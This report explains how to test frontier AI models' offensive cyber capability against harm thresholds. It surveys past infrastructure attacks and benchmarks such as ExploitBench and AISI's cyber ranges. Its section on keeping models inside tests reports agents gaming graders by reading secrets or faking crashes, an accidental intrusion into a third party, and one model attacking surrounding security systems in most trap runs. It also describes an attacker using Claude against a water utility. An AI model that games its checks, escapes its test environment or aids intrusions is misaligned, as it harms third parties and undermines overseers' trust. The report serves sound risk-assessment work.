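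The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that a loose group of cybercriminals first claimed responsibility, but investigators now suspect Russian hackers. InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, says the intruders got in months earlier through flaws in outdated software, stayed hidden and struck just before JLR was due to launch new models. It adds that the intruders never asked for money, and that British investigators lean towards thinking the aim was to do as much economic damage as possible.

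If the investigators are right, the attack was an infrastructure-scale campaign, even though the attackers entered only one company. It was probably a failed extortion attempt if the criminals were telling the truth, but the factories would have stood idle in either case.

### Does large harm need OT skill or many targets?

The Colonial and JLR attacks are strong evidence that large-scale harm does not always require OT skill or a long list of targets. In each case, the attackers broke into one company, which then halted its own physical operations because its computers had been compromised.

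A sceptic could reply that both attackers were lucky. Criminals often hit companies with ransomware, and hardly any of those attacks close a pipeline or idle a car industry. If JLR's intruders had attacked the furniture wholesaler from the earlier example instead, there would have been no noticeable effect on the economy. The damage was so large because the pipeline supplied a whole region and JLR supported thousands of other firms.

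This explains why such damage is rare, but it doesn't show that it is hard to cause. Anyone who reads business news can identify companies that many others depend on. It is harder to predict whether a given company will shut down, and for how long, and Colonial's attackers may not have expected a shutdown. But an attacker who wants this kind of damage can attack several such companies instead of predicting which one will shut down.

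Testing whether a model can break into one well-defended company therefore gives some evidence of whether it could reach the $1 billion level. Meta's first threshold, which covers this kind of compromise and doesn't mention harm, may be a better warning sign than it looks. The link is weaker for attacks on essential services. A water utility may be able to run its pumps by hand while its office computers are down, so destroying the billing system might not cut off anyone's water.

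### NotPetya and shared software

In June 2017, companies in Ukraine, and soon in many other countries, began losing whole networks to malware called NotPetya. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data. According to the trade site Smarter MSP, Russian intelligence officers had broken into the servers of M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine, and sent the malware out through a software update. They had been hiding a back door in M.E.Doc's updates since April, about ten weeks earlier.

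Once inside a company, NotPetya spread on its own. It used an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, for a flaw Microsoft had fixed months earlier, and a tool that reads passwords from a computer's memory. A company could install the fix on nearly every machine and still lose them all, because the malware could enter through one unpatched computer and use the passwords it found there to access the others.

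Fortune (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk expected the NotPetya attack to cost it up to $300 million, much of it for replacing tens of thousands of PCs and servers. CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* gives early losses of $300 million for FedEx and $310 million for the drug maker Merck, which brings the total for the three companies to about $910 million. The usual estimate for the whole attack, from a White House assessment, is about $10 billion. If that is roughly right, most of the damage fell on companies that accounts of the attack seldom mention, or came to light later.

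The attackers behind NotPetya needed almost no multi-target coordination because they ran one operation, against a software supplier, and the supplier's customers received the malware automatically. They needed no OT knowledge, but they did need the skill to write code that spreads reliably through networks they had never seen, and the patience to stay inside M.E.Doc until they were ready.

The attackers lost control of where NotPetya spread. When Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack in February 2018, Russia denied it and pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers as well. Someone who wanted to cut off five particular water utilities in a particular week could not have relied on NotPetya.

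### Comparing the damage with $1 billion and $100 billion

The next table compares the five attacks. For Ukraine and Poland, the comparison with $1 billion uses the rough division above, because neither attack has a reliable cost estimate.

| Attack | Organisations entered | Time inside | Damage | Against $1 billion | Against $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Six, of which three lost power | More than six months | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours | Almost certainly below | Below |
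| NotPetya, 2017 | One software supplier, then companies worldwide as the malware spread | About ten weeks at the supplier | About $10 billion | Above | Below |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | One | About a week | $4.4 million ransom and regional fuel shortages | Unclear | Below |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | One | Reportedly months | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in the UK | Above | Below |
| Poland, 2025 | At least 30 farms, two heat plants and a manufacturer | From 11 days to about nine months | Broken controllers and a short turbine outage, with no loss of supply | Almost certainly below | Below |

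The JLR attack is the clearest example of a single intrusion that caused more than $1 billion in losses. The low end of the estimated range is £1.6 billion, or about $2.1 billion. The Independent reports that JLR itself will bear more than half of the total cost, which would put its share above $1.2 billion, but InternetUA puts JLR's loss at only about $350 million. If the lower figure is right, the total exceeds $1 billion only when an assessor includes suppliers' and dealers' losses.

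Nearly all of the JLR total is lost production, and it is doubtful whether the wording in OpenAI's legal document, "property damages or losses", covers it. An assessor who read the phrase narrowly could conclude that the most expensive cyber attack in British history caused less than a billion dollars in qualifying losses.

NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, ten times the $1 billion threshold. Whether it was a single intrusion depends partly on the definition, since the attackers had to break into only one company themselves but their malware spread to many others. There is a good case that it was a single incident in the legal sense, because one software update started all the infections.

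None of the five attacks comes close to $100 billion in damage. NotPetya did about a tenth of that and the JLR attack about a fortieth. Estimates on that scale come from modelling. HSToday reports that in 2020 CISA reviewed studies of the cost of cyber incidents, in which hypothetical scenarios ranged from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion per event for the United States. The range is so wide mostly because the modellers made different assumptions.

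A $100 billion attack would be like forty JLR attacks at once, though the losses wouldn't simply add up. Some would overlap, because two car makers that share suppliers can't both bankrupt the same one. But each recovery might take much longer than JLR's five weeks. JLR had help from the FBI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and private security firms, and there aren't enough specialists to do the same for forty large companies in one month.

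An attacker could try to cause infrastructure-scale harm by breaking into forty companies separately, but that would require more coordination across targets than any of these cases shows. The attacker could instead look for a piece of software that all forty companies rely on. NotPetya, an attack on accounting software popular mainly in one country, suggests that this second approach is easier.

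We can't judge from past attacks how likely harm on this scale is. Perhaps nobody has caused $100 billion of damage because it is very hard to do. Or the people with the skill, most of whom work for governments, may have held back for fear of retaliation, while criminals prefer victims who stay in business and can pay. If lack of skill has been the limit, a more capable model could increase the most damage any attacker could do. But if skilled attackers have been holding back, the main danger is that a model gives the same skill to people who have no such restraint.

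### Capabilities required by each route

The final table lists what the attackers needed for each route. It omits zero-days because no published account shows that any of the five attacks depended on one. The attackers mostly relied on stolen or default passwords, malicious documents and flaws that software makers had already fixed. Investigators couldn't establish every step, and in Poland they never found out how the attackers got the new password for the mobile router. Still, an assessor who treats finding zero-days as the bottleneck for large-scale harm would have had trouble predicting any of these attacks. A steady supply of zero-days would matter most against companies whose defences can stop all other methods.

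| Route | IT intrusion | OT knowledge | Persistence | Multi-target coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation of equipment (Ukraine, Poland) | Entry to each target, then a way through to its control network | High in Ukraine, where the attackers learned three control systems and wrote firmware. Moderate in Poland, where they mainly disabled devices | More than six months in Ukraine, but only 11 days at the smaller Polish heat plant | Needed for a wide effect. Easier when sites share equipment and passwords |
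| Disruption through IT alone (Colonial, JLR) | Entry to one company that many others depend on | None | About a week at Colonial, reportedly months at JLR | None |
| Shared software (NotPetya) | Entry to one software supplier, and malware that spreads by itself | None | About ten weeks inside the supplier | Very little, because the malware does the spreading |

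## From a harm scenario to a list of capabilities to test

Past attackers needed very different skills for different routes to large-scale harm, so an assessor has to choose a route before choosing tests. Assessors usually work backwards from the harm. They specify the attacker, the target and the damage, then list everything the attacker would have to do. For each step, they ask what limits attackers today, and they test the model on the steps where its help would matter most.

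### Fixing the attacker, target and harm

The Frontier Model Forum recommends scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses and techniques they use, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds each scenario from an actor, a target and a "vector", the sequence of events that turns a threat into harm. It grades actors on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

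Combining every actor with every target and vector gives far too many scenarios. Murray and colleagues therefore favour attacks that have been common in the past, drop unrealistic scenarios and near-duplicates, and keep only those where they expect AI to help, which leaves nine. In one, attackers at the second-lowest level buy stolen passwords and take a company's data. In two others, attackers at the second-highest level cross from IT to OT and sabotage an infrastructure facility.

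When filtering for realism, Murray and colleagues leave out hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally can't do it. But if a model made such attacks possible, that would be exactly the kind of change an assessor is looking for. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, these cases are also hard to quantify, because there are currently no such attacks and so no baseline number to multiply. An assessor should probably keep at least one scenario like this anyway.

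### How Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sets out a way to find the bottlenecks in an attack. It argues that the main cyber danger of advanced models is that they could make the expensive parts of an attack far cheaper.

They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with Google's records of real incidents. They drew seven typical attack chains from these records, favouring attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. The chains are phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a service with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (secretly intercepting communications), zero-day attacks and two kinds of attack on websites.

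To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues combined Google's incident data with a survey of ten of the company's offensive security experts. The experts estimated what it would take to repeat each phase of thirteen famous attacks if a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. The researchers converted the working days into dollars and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it used at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

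Weaponisation, or preparing the malware or exploit, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and used about 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and used about 19%. Installing the malware used only 3%. The last phase, in which attackers carry out their objective, cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 when the unusually expensive SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020 is excluded.

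The 10% rule is easy to apply, but it measures the effort required of one kind of attacker. A step that takes an expert two days may stop a group completely if nobody in it knows how to begin. An assessor should therefore also ask how many people can do the step and how often they fail.

### The 50 challenges and what they leave out

Rodriguez and colleagues then selected 50 challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the private library of a testing company, Pattern Labs, so their solutions were unlikely to be in a model's training data. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50, including four of the eight easy challenges but only one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded at 40% of the tasks on staying hidden and about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. It often got command syntax wrong or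 kept trying small variations on a generic approach. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities.

Newer models have passed that level. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, though it took an unintended shortcut in two of them. Google had already commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google decided the model had reached its early-warning level but not the capability threshold. OpenAI rates Astra, an even newer model, as Critical.

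Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the framework covered every phase of the attack chain. The challenges include techniques from all seven phases but cover almost no OT. None of the seven chains is an attack on industrial equipment as such, although Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, appears as an example of a zero-day attack. The experts also estimated the costs of Stuxnet and the 2015 Ukrainian blackout. The survey therefore included work on the physical process, but the tests left it out. The techniques they cover in the last phase are all ways of getting data out of a network.

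The way the chains were selected probably explains this gap. If few people have tried to use AI against industrial equipment, a collection of past attempts will contain few examples, and favouring common attacks removes still more of the rare and very harmful ones. Google's harder challenges cover the same seven chains, so they may well have the same gap.

Coverage of multi-target operations is also limited. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring whether a model can repeat a task across many targets, and their malware chain includes NotPetya, which spread by itself. But they report the percentage of separate challenges solved, and a model could solve all 50 without having to carry out two attacks at the same time. Murray and colleagues criticize the chains for using categories such as phishing, which cover only one step of an attack. Their own list adds industrial sabotage, but each scenario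 concerns a single facility.

### A worked example: five towns without water

Suppose an attack on the five water utilities from the beginning leaves 200,000 people in five towns without running water for three days. The damage would have to average $5,000 per resident to reach the $1 billion in the legal definition, so this scenario probably falls below that figure, though a hospital without water could bring deaths. It fits Microsoft's High level better, since that covers highly disruptive attacks on critical infrastructure. Suppose also that the attackers are a small criminal group who are good at breaking into office networks but have never worked in a water plant.

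The table lists what they would have to do. The pass marks are illustrative, and an assessor would need to agree on them with water engineers and security specialists before testing.

| Capability needed | Suitable test | What counts as a pass | Could a person do it instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the utilities and the date | Planning exercise with fictional towns | Water engineers agree that the plan would leave the towns without water | Yes, with some knowledge of the industry |
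| Enter five office networks | Cyber range with active defenders | Gains a foothold in most runs before defenders remove it | Yes, this group already can |
| Cross from IT to OT | Range with separate IT and OT networks | Finds and enters the OT network without hints | Yes, but fewer intruders have the experience |
| Understand the plant | Questions about the documents of a fictional plant | Engineers agree that it can tell a loss of supply from a minor fault | Only someone with plant experience, whom this group lacks |
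| Stop the supply | Real controllers connected to a simulated plant | An independent record of the process shows that supply has stopped | A control engineer could |
| Keep it stopped | The same plant, with staff trying to restore service | Supply stays off for three simulated days | Perhaps, but it would take several skilled people |
| Stay inside until the date | Range that runs for weeks while staff change passwords and repair machines | Still has access to at least four utilities at the end | Yes, but somebody has to watch all five |
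| Make the outages coincide | Several ranges at once, with different equipment | At least four outages overlap for the full three days | Yes, with enough people |

For this group, the bottlenecks are probably the middle rows of the table, from crossing into OT to keeping the water off. Help with the office networks would save them time, but they could manage without it. A state team with its own control engineers might instead lack the people to run five operations at once, in which case the last two rows would deserve the most testing.

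A real intrusion gives some support for placing the bottlenecks there. In *AI in the Breach*, Dragos, an industrial security company, describes a January 2026 attack on a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. After the initial break-in, the attacker had Anthropic's Claude explore the office network. Claude wrote and repeatedly improved a 17,000-line attack program. It also identified a server that linked the office network to industrial systems, although the attacker had not explicitly told it to look for such systems, according to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026).

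Claude then tried many passwords on that server, but none worked. Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker got into the OT network or knew much about OT. The model sped up the IT work and supplied enough OT knowledge to recognise a promising target, but the operation stopped at the boundary between the IT and OT networks. This is only one case. A weaker password might have changed the outcome, and nobody knows how the attacker or the model would have handled the pumps.

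*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a model for setting the pass mark in the row on stopping the supply. AI agents start with network access to a real programmable logic controller, which runs a simulated industrial process, and try to cause a specified harmful condition. The scoring separates six stages, from finding the controller's network service to maintaining the harmful condition for long enough.

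The agents reached the last stage in 75 of 240 runs. In 98 runs they never obtained a valid reading from the controller. In another 62 they changed a value that the process depended on but failed to sustain the harmful condition. Those 62 runs would also have counted as successes if the test had only required the controller to accept a relevant command. The runs averaged only about half an hour of controller time, so they don't show whether an agent could keep a supply off for three days while staff worked to restore it, as staff did at the smaller Polish heat plant.

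The required success rate should also depend on the capability being tested. Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. That is sensible for writing an exploit, because attackers can practise on their own computers and keep the version that works. It is too lenient for entering a water utility's network, where each failure may alert the staff, so the rows for network entry should require success in most runs.

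### The same exercise for one company's data

Suppose the same group wants to copy one company's customer records. The next table lists the tests for this intrusion beside those for the water campaign.

| Capability needed | Test for the water campaign | Test for the data theft | What counts as a pass for the theft | Could a person do it instead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the target | Planning exercise | None needed | | Yes, easily |
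| Get in | Range with defenders, for five networks | Range with defenders, for one network | Gains a foothold in most runs | Yes, sometimes with a bought password |
| Reach the right system | Range with IT and OT networks | Range with an office network | Finds the customer database without hints | Yes |
| Understand what is there | Documents of a fictional plant | Exercise in sorting mixed files | Picks out the valuable records | Yes, easily |
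| Do the damage | Real controllers, a simulated plant and staff repairing it | Range that monitors outgoing data | Copies the records out before defenders stop it | Yes |
| Stay inside | Range that runs for weeks | Usually covered by the tests above | | Yes |
| Coordinate | Several ranges at once | None needed | | Not needed |

An assessor could test nearly everything in the theft column on one well-built cyber range. For the water campaign, the range would cover the entry into the office networks and perhaps the crossing into OT, but the assessor would still need engineers, industrial equipment and much longer tests for the rest.

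People can already do every part of the data theft, and this group has the skills, so finding that a model can do it too would not be very informative. A more useful test would measure how much time the model saves, or how many more companies the group could steal from in a month.

### Common mistakes

Assessors can end up testing what is easy to score. To link AI capabilities to their nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen existing sets of tests. Most lacked fixed scoring, realistic tasks or a clear order of difficulty, so they chose Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. All their estimates of how AI changes the risk rest on those two scores, even for the sabotage of infrastructure, although neither set tests control of industrial equipment.

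Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and there were few good alternatives in 2025. But an assessor can still list the capabilities before looking at the available tests. If a capability has no suitable test, its row should stay in the table with the test left blank, so that readers can see what nobody has measured.

Capability lists also often leave out the step that produces the harm. The Frontier Model Forum names five abilities that may strongly indicate that a model has reached a threshold: planning attacks, discovering zero-days, developing complex malware, gaining further privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. These would all help with the data theft, but none specifically concerns the pumps. A model could therefore do well on all five, and evaluators still wouldn't know whether it could cut off a town's water.

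A test of a whole attack can also mislead if the assessor assumes that the model has to do every step alone. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google's 13 simulated attacks, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the threshold. But that threshold is about uplift, and people who use a model can step in when it gets stuck. A model that finished nine-tenths of each attack would score zero, the same as one that failed at the first command. Google also had experts review the results, and they may have caught such differences, but the published score doesn't reflect them.

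A fairer test would score each step separately. When the model fails a step, the testers could supply the missing result, as a human partner might, and let it continue. They should do this only for steps that the attacker in the scenario could perform. The criminals in the water example could get a stuck model into an office network, but they would have no one who could explain the plant to it.

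## Testing whether a model can carry out a single intrusion

Most published results on recent models cover the early steps of an attack, such as finding a flaw, writing an exploit for it and moving through an office network. The tests range from one flaw in one program to a whole company network. The larger tests also tend to give the model less information at the start, so it has to work out more by itself.

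Capture-the-flag tasks are among the smallest tests, and they are nearly too easy for the best models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US think tank RAND, suggests that such tasks may be approaching saturation, the point at which scores are too high to tell models apart.

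### Exploiting a known flaw

A harder kind of test uses real flaws in widely used software. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome, Edge and related browsers. V8 is hardened against attack, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws.

The model gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch, which shows what the engineers changed to fix it. It therefore doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Attackers are in much the same position just after a software maker publishes an update, when many customers have yet to install it. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that had been fixed in an update many customers hadn't installed.

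Many earlier benchmarks gave only a pass or a fail, and some counted a crash as a pass, although crashing a program falls far short of controlling it. Lee and Brumley split the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 abilities on five levels. At the first level, the model's code only has to reach the faulty lines. At the second, it has to trigger the flaw, and at the third, it has to use the flaw to control memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain damage. At the fourth, it has to reach memory outside the sandbox. At the fifth, the model takes over the program, and the last of the 16 abilities is running code of the attacker's choosing.

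A program grades each exploit. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit can retrieve it. It runs three rounds with new secrets and gives credit only if the exploit passes all three, so an answer copied from an earlier round will fail. Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one step of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a limit on money or time would penalise models with high prices or slow servers.

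The table shows their May 2026 results for five of the nine models they tested. Each number is how many of the 41 flaws a model took to that level in at least one of three attempts.

| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
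| Controls memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Gets at memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting only the last row would give four of these models the same score of zero, even though Haiku could rarely trigger a flaw and GPT-5.5 came within one step of the top on one flaw. Scoring models on whether they triggered the flaw would instead make GPT-5.5 look misleadingly close to Mythos Preview.

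The amount of help models received also changed the results. When the testers' software reminded models to submit their work and to keep going, GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the sandbox for 22 flaws instead of 13. With the same reminders, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical failures. When GPT-5.5 worked through OpenAI's command-line tool, it ran its own code on one flaw. An assessor who tries only one set-up may therefore underestimate a model.

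By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, or something close to them, in training (contamination). This worry was reasonable because the flaws go back to 2024, and Lee and Brumley had published the tasks and the public models' attempts online.

OpenAI responded by building a set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently, labelled June to August 2026. OpenAI says that Astra ran its own code far more often than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced much less text. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the newer set. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the score must either average several attempts or include partial credit.

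The commentary treats the drop from 100% to 39% as a measure of how little the first score showed. Contamination probably explains some of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder, since OpenAI picked only serious ones. The lower figure is still more useful to an assessor, because it leaves room to compare future models and better reflects the conditions an attacker would face in the weeks after an update.

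### Finding the flaw first

In the newer V8 test, Astra also discovered two zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported, while working on the known ones, and used them in an exploit chain. OpenAI said it was reporting both to V8's developers.

OpenAI also had experts assess Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Besides the browser exploit chain mentioned earlier, the model found several flaws in the operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. This is stronger evidence of skill than a benchmark score, because nobody knew beforehand that a route existed. But it is harder to compare with other models, because OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts or hours the work took, or how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done with the same experts.

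The security testing company Irregular tried to combine the advantages of both kinds of test in its FrontierCyber suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the suite as 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that the testers can verify, but they haven't planted a flaw or worked out a route to the goal. The model may need to find a zero-day, or it may be able to use a known flaw in a realistic configuration.

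Irregular also ran its Atomic suite, 22 narrower challenges on attacking networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. These are closer to capture-the-flag tasks. The next table compares the two models on both suites.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
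| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None solved | None solved |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The Atomic suite can no longer measure improvement beyond Astra on two of its three topics. FrontierCyber still can, since Astra failed most of its challenges. Irregular assigned FrontierCyber's difficulty labels by predicting how hard each challenge would be. However, both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol even did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. The labels may reflect what people find difficult, so neither model solving an Elite challenge is a less reliable sign of a ceiling than it first appears.

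The evasion scores hardly changed between the two models. Astra became much better at getting into systems but little better at avoiding detection, at least on these tasks. An attacker who breaks into a company with a good security team needs both skills. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic challenges at least once. The two it never solved were both about evasion, since it had perfect averages on the other topics.

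Some of the flaws Astra found on FrontierCyber would be directly useful in an intrusion. One affects a widely used open-source database, including its latest release, and would let anyone who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Astra also ran its own code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox. In normal use, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

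Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was not able to attack fully hardened targets successfully. OpenAI reports successful exploits against a hardened browser and operating system. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's experts concentrated on a few targets while Irregular ran a large fixed set, and the two companies may define "hardened" differently. An assessor who quotes one finding should also quote the other.

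### Keeping a model inside the test

A model that is good at breaking into systems may attack the test itself. Lee and Brumley found ways to cheat in early versions of their benchmark, such as reading the grader's secret values from disk or faking a crash, and blocked them before the main runs.

Sometimes a test does more harm than producing a false score. According to OpenAI, agents taking ExploitGym, another set of exploit tasks, compromised a third party's systems in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. This was an accidental single intrusion against a real organisation. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring.

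It also turned ExploitGym's hardest tasks into a trap to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. An assessor should look for the same behaviour in the logs of any exploit test, because scores alone don't show whether a model got its answer this way.

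### The Last Ones

An attacker who has an exploit still has to do more work to take control of a company. AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to measure whether a model can do this work. The range simulates a corporate network, which the model attacks in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A newer version finished 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and GPT-5.5 finished 3. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck.

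Completing a long chain of steps requires a model to be more reliable at each step than completing a single task does. Suppose, for illustration, that every step is equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. If p is the chance of completing a step, the chance of completing all 32 is p³². A model that succeeds at 96% of the steps it tries would finish only 27% of its attempts, and one that succeeds at 98% would finish 52%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can usually try again, so these figures aren't estimates for Mythos Preview, but they show how a small improvement at each step can turn occasional success into regular success.

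AISI also counts the steps that each model completes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which hasn't finished the range, averaged 16. Mythos Preview finished the range in three runs, and its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. This is easy to miss if we compare only whether each model finished.

The network in this range was small and weakly defended. The AI Security Institute describes the result as evidence about attacks in which the attacker already has access to the network. The range's designers had also made sure that a route to the end existed, so a model that got stuck had good reason to keep looking. An attacker inside a real company can't be sure that there is a route to find.

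### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, a range AISI made public in December 2026, has no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network, so it covers only IT and, despite its name, doesn't represent an energy plant. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network's fictional owner is a company doing sensitive commercial research.

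AISI spent five months building and securing the range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate sections for corporate systems, management and research, each with its own accounts and administrators. The range includes a special workstation for sensitive administrative work, as a company like this would have. Its machines run security software, and its internal traffic is signed or encrypted.

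The model starts on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no user account. It has to take administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section, and it proves this by recovering a scrambled version of the main administrator's password. AISI tells it only the goal.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to go unbeaten for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

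A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve attempts very probably has a true success rate above three-quarters, though it may not always succeed. A model with a true rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. This conclusion is far more certain than any that ten attempts with mixed results on The Last Ones could support. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is slightly less reliable because it leaves out runs that didn't finish.

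AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models had to find a weakness that the designers and their reviewers had missed, whereas on a range with a planted weakness, a model might do well by recognising a standard puzzle.

Without a planned route, testers can't list the steps in advance, as they did for The Last Ones. A model that fails, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, therefore gets no credit for how far it went.

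### How realistic Zero Energy was

AISI tested the models under conditions that differed from those of a real attack. Some differences made the task easier, and others may have made it harder.

| Condition | Compared with attacking a real company |
|---|---|
| No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack | Easier. Only automatic security software stood in the way |
| A router error let the models pass as machines inside the network | Easier. They could skip breaking into the outward-facing machines |
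| AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation | Easier than a company that uses the feature |
| The machines had security updates from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated company, but many companies are behind too |
| AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than using the public versions, which may refuse or block the work |
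| The network was small, with no real users and no neglected old systems | Mixed. There was less to search, but nobody to trick and less neglected equipment to exploit |
| Everything ran on the company's own premises | Different. Most organisations now rely on cloud services, which the range leaves out |

The router error affects the result most directly. AISI had meant the models to start outside the network and first break into internet-facing machines, but the error let the models reach protected internal services straight away. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from a favourable position, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside.

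How much this error matters depends on the attacker. In the blackouts and shutdowns described earlier, attackers often got in with stolen passwords or malicious documents, and criminals can buy passwords. An attacker with a working login may start from a position at least as good as the one the router gave the models, so the error doesn't weaken the result much in that case. But the result doesn't show that an attacker with only the model and an internet connection could complete the first step.

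The lack of a security team is a more serious gap. A skilled defender who noticed the attack might have disconnected a machine or reset an account, forcing the model to start again. Astra's flat evasion score on Irregular's tests is a reason to expect this to happen quite often. AISI could repeat the runs with defenders to find out, and RAND recommends including defenders in evaluations generally.

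Zero Energy is still not an easy target. Many real companies have weaker security settings, older machines and nobody monitoring their networks at night. A typical small firm might well be easier for the model to take over than this range, though a bank with a good security team would probably be harder.

### The price of an intrusion

The successful runs were cheap. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, so the newer version was about 60% cheaper. The fastest solve took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin.

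By comparison, Lee and Brumley spent an average of $204 on each of Mythos Preview's attempts to exploit a single V8 flaw in May. The tasks and the companies' prices differ, but by November an attacker would have paid less to take over this whole network than for one attempt at a browser exploit six months earlier.

These figures cover only the use of the model. A real attacker would also have to choose a victim, pay for servers that can't easily be traced and find a way round the model's safeguards. But RAND's researchers saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Similarly, a real network could cost less to break into than a fresh copy of a range if defenders had only partly removed an earlier intruder.

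Such low prices would mainly let ransomware gangs attack faster and more often, but they might give people without the gangs' skills a chance to carry out attacks they never could before. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy doesn't show how large either effect would be.

### From one network to a campaign

Zero Energy is quite relevant to an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover, which did its damage through one company's IT. If such a company has weak monitoring, a model like GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off could probably do most of the technical work for a few hundred dollars. That matters to an assessor concerned with the $1 billion level, even though no run on the range went on to disrupt anything.

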